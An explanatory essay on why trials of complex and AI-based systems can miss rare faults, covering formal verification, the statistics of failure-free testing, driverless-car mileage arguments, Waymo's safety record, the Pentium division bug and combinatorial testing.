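# Why physical trials of complex AI systems can miss faults that exhaustive or formal checks find

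## What a test shows and what a proof shows

Engineers can check a computer-based system in two ways before people rely on it. They can test it by running it and watching what happens, or they can reason from its design about everything it could do. The strictest form of that reasoning is formal verification, a mathematical argument, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system meets an exact statement of what it must do. Most projects rely on testing, which runs the actual system, but a system can pass every trial and still contain a defect that only an unusual input, timing or combination of conditions triggers. Formal methods find some of these defects but have limitations of their own. AI systems are harder to check either way because part of their behaviour comes from training, not from rules that somebody wrote.

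### A braking controller

In an invented example, a car's emergency brake controller receives the car's speed and the gap to a stationary obstacle ahead from a sensor. It computes the stopping distance as the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is fixed at 8 metres per second squared, and applies the brakes when that distance is at least as large as the gap. The programmer stored the speed as a whole number of tenths of a metre per second and kept its square in a 16-bit field, which holds whole numbers up to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. At 25.5 metres per second (about 92 km/h), the square is 65,025 and the controller correctly computes a stopping distance of 40.6 metres. At 25.6 metres per second, the square is 65,536, one more than the field can hold, so the field and the computed stopping distance are both zero and the controller does not apply the brakes.

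The narrow field is a *fault*, a defect in the system, also called a bug. A car that runs into the obstacle at 25.6 metres per second is a *failure*, an occasion on which the system does something it should not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an intermediate step, an *error*, which is a wrong value inside the system that a well-designed system may catch before it causes a failure. Here the error is the zero in the field. As long as every car with this controller stays below 90 km/h, the fault is *latent*, meaning that it is present but has not yet caused a failure. Software does not wear out as a brake pad does, so this fault is in the car from the first day and does not change.

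A *trial* is one observed run of the real system, or of a simulation of it, such as one drive towards a foam target. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether the result was right, such as an engineer with a tape measure or a second program that computes the right answer independently. The *specification* is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "whenever the true stopping distance is at least the gap, the brakes are on". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that nearly all verification needs a specification, whatever the technique.

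*Coverage* is the share of the code, branches, states or situations that a set of tests has exercised. Full coverage of the code can still miss a fault. Two trials of the brake at 50 km/h, one with a distant obstacle and one with a near obstacle, run every line of the program and take both of its branches. Code coverage is then 100 per cent, but the trials miss the fault because the line that squares the speed gives right answers for stored speeds from 0 to 255 and wrong ones from 256 upwards.

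### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of what trials can show is in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". People usually quote the line as a slogan, but Dijkstra presented it as a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

Dijkstra's university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which few they would ask for. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, and may miss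 whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to look inside the box, because how convincingly anyone can show a program to be correct depends on its internal structure as well as its outward behaviour. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he drew the stronger conclusion that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone.

He had another reason for wanting something better than sampling. If a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of about *p* to the power *N*. A program with a thousand components, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, has roughly one chance in 23,000 of being correct. The formula treats the components as independent, which real ones seldom are, but it shows why a level of confidence that is high enough for one small part can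 be far too low when a large system depends on many such parts.

### Neighbouring inputs

Engineers have always tested samples. They don't load a bridge with every possible weight, but if it sags two centimetres under ten tonnes and eight under forty, they can expect it to sag between two and eight centimetres under twenty-five tonnes.

The computer scientist David Parnas explained why this habit does not carry over to software. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the United States government on computing for its planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and sent eight essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that traditional engineering products hold "no hidden surprises" because continuous functions describe their behaviour, so a small change in input brings a small change in output. Engineers can therefore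 analyse the system mathematically and use tests to confirm that its components stay within their normal operating range. Software passes through an enormous number of discrete states, and the functions that describe it are not continuous. Parnas regarded this as a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

In *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods* (1997), C. Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center wrote that testers of a continuous system can interpolate and extrapolate from the inputs they tried to those they did not. In software, he wrote, a slightly different input may change the outcome at several decision points and send the program down another path. For example, a tester who has watched the braking controller stop correctly at every multiple of ten from 10 to 90 km/h has no grounds for a conclusion about 93 km/h.

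Holloway reported this argument to criticise how advocates of formal methods used it. He accepted that software has design flaws and that engineers must deal with them. But he found no support for the last step, from the weakness of testing to the merit of formal methods, where advocates assumed that more rigour means better results. The objection is fair. Discontinuity shows that a sample of tests is weak evidence about untested inputs, but the case for proof needs separate evidence.

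Parnas's contrast also needs a qualification that matters for AI. Continuity alone does not justify interpolating between two tested points, because a continuous function can rise very steeply between them. The tester also needs a limit on how steep the function can be. Most neural networks compute scores that are continuous functions of their inputs, yet a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change which label scores highest.

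### When trying everything is possible

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay titled after Dijkstra's sentence, gives an exception to his "never". If a function has finitely many inputs, testing every one proves it correct. Parnas made the same point about early digital equipment, which had so few states that engineers could test them all. Modern hardware has far more states, but much of it consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test in full, a repetition that software seldom has.

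How far exhaustive testing can go depends on the number of possible inputs. If the braking controller receives the speed and the gap as 16-bit numbers, together they have 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations.

| Input | Number of cases | Time at a billion cases a second |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone (16 bits) | 65,536 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| Speed and gap (32 bits) | 4,294,967,296 | 4.3 seconds |
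| Dijkstra's two factors (54 bits) | 1.8 × 10^16 | 208 days |
| Two 64-bit numbers (128 bits) | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

The exhaustive test that Dijkstra estimated would take 10,000 years would now take 208 days on one fast machine, or about five hours on a thousand. The test in the last row would take several hundred billion times the age of the universe, so it is out of reach on any hardware.

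For the controller, a program could feed in all 4.3 billion pairs of readings, compare each answer with one from wider arithmetic, and expose the fault within seconds. The same number of drives on a test track, at one a minute, would take about 8,000 years. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for an isolated piece of code but not for the car that contains it. It also depends on the code keeping no memory of earlier readings. If the controller bases its output on the last ten pairs, its input grows to 320 bits and the number of cases rises to about 2 × 10^96.

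### Reasoning about many inputs at once

Formal checking avoids running inputs one at a time by treating a whole set of them as one object. Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues give a small example in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems*. A program divides by *z* + 2, where *z* = 3*x* + 6*y* − 1 and *x* and *y* may be any integers. Substitution gives *z* + 2 = 3(*x* + 2*y*) + 1. The divisor is therefore never zero, because it always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and zero leaves no remainder. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of *x* and *y*, whereas a tester could try a billion pairs and still not know whether another would make the divisor zero.

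The same method works for the braking controller. The square of the stored speed must fit in its field for every speed the car can reach, say up to 700 tenths of a metre per second. A checker searches for a whole number up to 700 whose square exceeds 65,535, the most the field can hold. It finds one, perhaps 256, and returns it as a *counterexample*, a specific input that breaks the specification. If the programmer then widens the field to 32 bits, it can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. The largest speed a 16-bit number can express is 65,535, and its square is 4,294,836,225, so this one comparison shows that the square of every stored speed fits.

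Verifiers for neural networks follow the same pattern. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the claim to be checked as a property ψ that holds of the network's output *f*(*x*) for all *x* in a set *X*. The verifier searches for an *x* in *X* that violates ψ. Engineers have a counterexample if it finds one, and a proof if it establishes that none exists.

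Reasoning of this kind can also cover every route through a program without following each one separately. Dijkstra considered a sequence of *N* if-then-else statements, which allows 2^*N* different routes. Following each route through its *N* steps takes *N* × 2^*N* steps of reasoning. Establishing what each statement achieves, whichever branch it takes, needs two steps per statement, and combining the results needs *N* more, for a total of 3*N*. For thirty statements, the first method takes about 32 billion steps and the second takes 90. The second method works only if the program consists of parts that a reader can understand one at a time.

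A proof's conclusion is guaranteed only when its assumptions hold. The divisor above is never zero for mathematical integers, but on a processor whose 32-bit arithmetic wraps around, it is zero when *x* = 1,431,655,765 and *y* = 0.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, using Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever halt. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "brakes correctly at every speed and gap". Given any program P, they could write a new program that first runs P to its end and then acts as a correct braking controller. The new program brakes correctly if P halts and never brakes if P runs for ever.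 The checker would therefore determine whether P halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general.

The theorem concerns a single procedure that must answer correctly for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, as with the 32-bit field, and write critical software in restricted forms that can be checked, for instance with a finite number of states. They can also build tools that accept any program but are sometimes wrong or undecided. Engineers choose which kind of mistake such a tool makes. According to Dutertre and colleagues, for everyday debugging they may let it miss some real errors so that it raises few false alarms, while for certification they accept more false alarms to catch every error of the kind in question.

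### The parts of an AI system

A modern version of the brake replaces the simple sensor with a camera and a neural network that estimates from each image whether a pedestrian is ahead and how far away. The network is the *learned component*. It works alongside ordinary software, including the code that computes stopping distances. Both run on hardware, which consists of the camera, the processor and the hydraulics. The environment outside the system includes roads, weather and other people.

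A check can be sound in some respects and still fail in another. Stopping-distance code may be correct for a car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, which takes 39 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 312 metres, and examining the code, however closely, will not reveal this.

The learned component is hard to inspect for a different reason. In the ordinary source code, a reviewer can find the line that squares the speed and ask whether the field is wide enough for the result. In the network, a typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The code for this arithmetic is short and readable, but it would be much the same if the network recognised handwriting. The network detects pedestrians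 because of its weights, perhaps millions of them, which were set during training by repeated small adjustments that reduced the mistakes on example images. No requirement corresponds to a weight of 0.0371, and its effect on the output depends on the image and on many other weights. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to this experimental way of building, which leaves the inner workings too opaque to support the understanding that justified confidence requires. Dijkstra's remedy for the black box was to look inside, but the contents of a network do not divide into parts that a reviewer can check one by one.

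A computer can still calculate with the weights because, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, a network follows a precise sequence of instructions like any other program. Deciding what to prove is often harder. No one can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, and the same notes remark that anyone who could probably wouldn't need the network. Verifiers therefore usually work on narrower properties, most often that the label on a given image stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the pixels.

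A proof of that sort, or a proof about the braking code, covers one component. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that each meet their own requirements combine to do harm, and they class several of the worst recent accidents as system failures. Suppose the network correctly reports the distance from the camera behind the windscreen, but the braking code was written for a distance measured from the front bumper. Each component passes its own checks, and the car stops about two metres too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that local proofs contribute to the safety of the whole system only when engineers have also justified the assumptions behind them and the interfaces between the parts.

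## How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

A single test drive would expose that two-metre error, because it affects every stop. A fault that affects one stop in a million is much harder to find by driving. Trials can put an upper bound on how often a system fails, but they cannot establish that it has no such faults. Calculating the bound requires no knowledge of the system's internals, so the method works equally well for a controller, a neural network or a whole car. Engineers can also use it to work out in advance how many trials they need, and for the rarest failures the number is often more than anyone can run.

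### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* passes and no failures, testers usually reject any value of *p* that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely.

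Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50 per cent it becomes 0.7.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | At one trial a minute | At a thousand trials a second |
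|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 (one in a thousand) | 2,995 | 2 days | 3 seconds |
| 10^-6 (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years | 50 minutes |
| 10^-9 (one in a billion) | about 3 billion | 5,700 years | 35 days |

The last column is realistic only for software that engineers can run apart from the machine it controls.

"95 per cent confidence" here means that a system whose failure rate is *p* or worse would pass a test of this length at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system is better than *p* may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

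A system that is better than the limit can also fail the test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3/*p* trials, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 26 per cent chance. A tester who sees one failure can continue, but then needs about 4.7/*p* trials in total, or 6.3/*p* after two failures.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. They do not consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

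By the rule of three, a test of that requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar figure by calculating the probability that a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours. For an observer with no prior opinion about the program's reliability, that probability is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A program must therefore run for a billion hours without failing before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more.

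In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure. With ten copies, which is as many as budgets usually allow, they would wait 114,000 years on average. To meet this requirement, a flight-control program that takes in new readings ten times a second, or 360,000 times in ten hours, must have a chance of failure below 2.8 × 10^-15 on each reading.

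Butler and Finelli then checked whether data from debugging could reduce the testing needed. *Reliability growth models* predict a program's future failure rate by extrapolating from how the rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner requirement after 23 repairs, but waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

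Testing finds frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which the ratio of total testing time to the estimated average time to the next failure was 22 at the 40th failure and 70 at the 130th. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of these "5,000-year bugs" in large IBM systems at over 60 per cent. On either figure, programmers can remove many faults without making the system noticeably safer.

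Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently on one in 100,000 inputs, they would both fail on one in 10 billion. However, an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments with such versions found an improvement, but a much smaller one than independence would give.

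Testers can run enough trials on some systems to rule out a rare failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day in service, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can check the same requirement in about 1.3 years. Computers have become much cheaper since. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but pointed out that other doubts then limit confidence in the results. The oracle may be wrong, or the equipment that feeds in the test cases may not behave like the real surroundings. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners will pay for.

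### 275 million miles

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. It repeats the aerospace argument of 1993, and Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the report cites neither of the earlier papers.

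Kalra and Paddock started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or a probability of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. Dividing 2.996 (the rule's 3 before rounding) by this probability gives 275 million miles, the distance cars would have to drive without a death to rule out a higher death rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

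This is the easiest of the three tests in the report, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, a tester has to observe some deaths. At 95 per cent confidence, the uncertainty in a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that a car is 20 per cent safer than people takes even more miles.

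| Miles required, by type of event | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no worse than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

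The last row assumes that the tester also wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock considered even these distances optimistic, because the calculations assume that the human rate is known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Many crashes also go unreported, perhaps 60 per cent by one estimate the report cites.

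### What the driverless record can support

At the time of the RAND report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That was too few miles to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The mileage Waymo lists for five areas adds up to 271 million miles through June 2026.

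Waymo compares this record with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault. The table's last two columns are approximate because they come from the company's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 (82%) | 1,030 | 185 |
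| Airbag deployment | 357 (82%) | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 (95%) | 58 | 3 |

With counts in the hundreds, chance cannot explain the difference in injury crashes. Any serious doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, which requires judgments about which roads are comparable and how to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. Underreporting matters most for minor crashes, where it is worst. If the estimate leaves out unreported human crashes, it makes people look safer than they are and understates Waymo's advantage.

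The claim about serious injuries is now strong too. The 95 per cent reduction is based on only about three crashes, but if the true average were above 7.8, three or fewer would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that Waymo's rate is at most about 13 per cent of the human one, if the human figure of 58 is right. The estimate has also stayed fairly steady as the miles have built up. Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction at 220 million miles, and an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, summarised in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries.

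Outsiders have scrutinized the data, but only partly. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Analysts cited in the article caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo's mileage is too low to support firm conclusions about deaths, which its headline figures include in "serious injury or worse". At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold, 275 million miles. One death would raise the threshold to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 710 million. The national rate is also a poor guide to these streets, since it includes motorways, country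 roads and motorcycles.

The safer the cars are, the sooner trials can show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take more than 50 years to establish that they are 20 per cent less deadly than human drivers. If they are several times less deadly, the fleet could pass one of the thresholds above within about two years, provided that all its miles count as trials of the same system.

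### What the count takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini defended the RAND argument. Strigini wrote that its conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, provided that the system and its pattern of use do not change.

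Trials that repeat each other are not independent. Ordinary software with no memory produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, so a tester who runs 3,000 different cases a thousand times each gets 3 million passes from only 3,000 independent trials. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, but not one in a million. Trials of cars in a fleet can also be dependent because the cars share software and maps, so an unusual event that disrupts one car may disrupt all those nearby on the same afternoon.

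To resemble real use, tests must follow the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in service. Zhao and colleagues treat test driving as a random sample from that profile. Ordinary miles can therefore yield a failure rate, but a set of hand-picked difficult situations cannot unless the tester also knows how common each situation is. If the braking controller with the narrow field makes one in a thousand of its test stops above 92 km/h, but customers make half of their stops above that speed, it will fail 500 times as often in use as in testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and in 1993 nobody knew how to convert a figure from one site into a figure for another.

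A software update, whether a routine release or a recall repair, breaks the assumption that the system has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero, and the tester has to run the new version for a long time without a failure to be as confident as before.

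At 4 million miles a week, a fleet takes about 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles. If its owner changed the driving software every month, each version would cover only about 17 million miles. That is plenty for comparing injuries but about a sixteenth of what the easiest test for deaths requires. The pooled record of 271 million miles describes the average of all the versions that drove them. It applies to today's version only if the owner has good reason to think that each update left the car at least as safe.

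### Starting from a belief

Most engineers know something about how a system was built and how similar systems performed before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the results of trials. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. The risk is that the prior, rather than the trials, determines the conclusion. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a tester must show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The tester can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it from the start.

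*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this risk. The assessor specifies only the part of the prior that evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic complete prior consistent with that part. The method goes back to work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from the premise that nobody can be certain of a safety claim and that expert judgement will therefore continue to play a part.

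Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in 100 million trials, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million. The method assigns the 90 per cent to a failure rate of one in 100 million, the worst rate that the belief allows. It assigns the remaining 10 per cent to a rate just above one in a million, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass every trial. The odds in favour of the system start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 755,000 trials without a failure, a quarter of the 3 million that the rule of three requires. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure at the start needs 2.97 million, almost the same as the rule of three, and one who is only 10 per cent sure needs about 5.2 million.

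The saving is legitimate only if the 90 per cent figure is. It also depends on what the records contain, as Salako and Muhammad found in August 2026 in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a coarse log records only that it failed, not which way. They show that a pessimistic method can stop being pessimistic when it is given such vague data.

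As long as the monitor never fails, the coarse and detailed logs lead to the same conclusion, but after one failure they can lead to very different ones. Suppose the assessor's evidence allows that a good monitor never raises false alarms and only very rarely misses a danger. The most pessimistic prior assigns all its probability of a good monitor to that kind. A false alarm in the detailed log rules that kind out, so confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor with the coarse log doesn't know that the failure was a false alarm, and calculates that a finite run of successes will restore confidence.

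If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, confidence can recover, but this may be very slow. In one of the paper's cases, the detailed analysis requires about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as the coarse analysis. The remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and keep the lowest confidence. These scenarios are illustrative and use deliberately extreme priors. They show possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, though these may be quite unlikely.

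Detailed logs are hard to get. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor doubts that the trials are independent, confidence first rises as successes accumulate and then falls back towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions. Their results apply only between significant updates to the system.

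### A billion answers a day

The same arithmetic applies to language models, on a different scale. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with a probability of one in ten million. The chance that it does so at least once in a test of 100,000 answers is 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^100,000, or about 1 per cent, so the developers will almost certainly see no dangerous answers. In a service that gives a billion answers a day, the same model will produce about 100 dangerous ones.

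By the rule of three, the clean test rules out only failure rates above about three in 100,000, so that service could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, the developers need 30 million answers without a failure. A model can generate that many, but a person or a program has to judge each one. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms over the test, while a model that fails once in ten million answers would give only about three dangerous ones. People would have to read all the flagged answers to find any dangerous ones. If the judge also misses half of the dangerous answers, the test has to be twice as long.

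The test questions must also resemble what users ask, which is difficult when some users are trying to provoke bad answers. Failures are seldom spread evenly. A failure rate of one in ten million could come from a single subject that appears in one request in a million and that the model gets wrong one time in ten. A tester sampling requests at random would need 30 million answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that failure, while a tester who suspected the subject would need about 29 questions about it.

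## How a fault passes the tests

Most faults that survive testing, like the one confined to a single subject, have a narrow trigger. It may be a few special inputs, a rare combination of settings or unlucky timing. Extra trials expose some of these faults but don't help find others, so testers need to know which kinds the system might have.

### Five blank cells

Intel began selling the Pentium processor in 1993. The following year Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, found that his Pentium gave a wrong answer when it divided 1 by 824,633,702,441.

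The Pentium used a form of long division in base 4. At each step, the circuit chose the next digit of the quotient, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by four. To save time, it used the leading bits of the remainder and divisor to look up the digit in a table of 2,048 cells. The possible digits were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Sometimes more than one digit would work, but the remainder could never be allowed to exceed 8/3 of the divisor. Five of the table's cells held 0 when they should have held 2.

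*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows why one wrong digit makes the quotient wrong. If the remainder is just under 8/3 of the divisor, subtracting twice the divisor leaves just under 2/3, and multiplying by four brings it back to just under 8/3. If the circuit instead subtracts nothing, the next remainder is about ten times the divisor, which is too large for later digits to correct.

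Only about one random division in nine billion goes wrong, even though five of the table's 2,048 cells are wrongly blank and a single division uses the table dozens of times. Edelman proved that the circuit can reach one of these blank cells only from the cell directly below it, and only when the divisor's fifth to tenth binary digits after the point are all ones. About one random divisor in 205 has this pattern and falls in one of the five faulty columns. Even with such a divisor, only about one dividend in 43 million produces an error on average.

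By the rule of three, a tester needs about 26 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a wrong result. Gwennap says in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that a 100 MHz Pentium could do at most 220 billion a day, so the divisions would take about three hours. But the tester also needs 26 billion correct answers to compare with the results, and before the chip exists, the tester can run only a much slower simulation. Intel found the fault in its own tests in mid-1994, after the Pentium had been on sale for a year.

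Nicely had an oracle because his program added up reciprocals of prime numbers by two methods and ran on several types of computer. In *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), he recounts that in October 1994 the totals from a Pentium and an older 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He narrowed the difference down to one pair of primes, then spent over two weeks ruling out his own code, the compiler and the circuit boards. The compiler was a plausible cause because he had already found a separate bug in it.

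Anyone who knew how the divider worked could have found the fault much sooner. Tim Coe, an engineer who designed such circuits, worked out from the wrong answers that the dangerous divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or those numbers multiplied by a power of two. He estimated that divisors such as 2.9999995 fail about once in 200,000 divisions, which cuts the number of tests needed from 26 billion to 600,000. Edelman describes a test program by Kahan that picks numbers on and near the boundaries in the table, and a method by Bryant that checks the table itself. But Edelman also quotes a warning from Pratt, who ran the most extensive experiments on the fault, that testers may never aim at a cell they believe no calculation can reach.

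Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries while loading the table into the chip's design. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope, finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The pattern of all 16 fits a mathematical mistake about where the table's upper edge should lie. If so, the intended table was itself wrong, and comparing the chip with it would have shown no differences.

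How often users would get a wrong answer depended on the operational profile. Intel assumed 1,000 independent divisions a day and calculated one error every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold competing processors, assumed 4.2 million a day and a much higher error rate per division, and calculated one every 24 days. Gwennap thought Intel's estimate was closer for ordinary users, because recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. Engineers running 100 million divisions a day could expect an error about every three months. Intel eventually replaced the chips for anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

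### Conditions that have to coincide

Two numbers determine whether a division on the Pentium goes wrong. Other faults need several conditions to hold at once. Suppose a driver-assistance system fails only when it is raining, it is dark and the car is towing a trailer. A tester could run these four trials:

| Trial | Rain | Dark | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
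| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no |

For any two columns, all four combinations of yes and no appear somewhere in the table. Testers call such a table a *covering array*, and this one covers all pairs. Its tests would expose any fault that depends on just two of the conditions, but none of them combines rain, darkness and a trailer.

The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty on/off settings have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight tests can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of settings. The tester turns every setting off in one test, then turns each setting on in a different group of four of the other seven tests. There are 35 such groups, enough for twenty settings. Any two settings are both off in the all-off test. They are both on in at least one other test, because any two groups of four chosen from seven tests must overlap. Since the groups differ,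 each setting is also on in some test where the other is off.

Eight tests are far too few to cover larger combinations. Any five settings have 32 possible combinations, and eight tests can try at most eight of them, so at least three quarters of all five-way combinations go untried.

Whether this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger real faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo collected evidence on this from several kinds of software. Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 gave enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected the flaw in 97 per cent of those, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70 per cent of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. None of the 329 errors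 reported in a NASA data system needed more than six either.

Testing every pair of input values was less effective for the Remote Agent, an early AI planner that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 mission. It caught over 80 per cent of some kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces.

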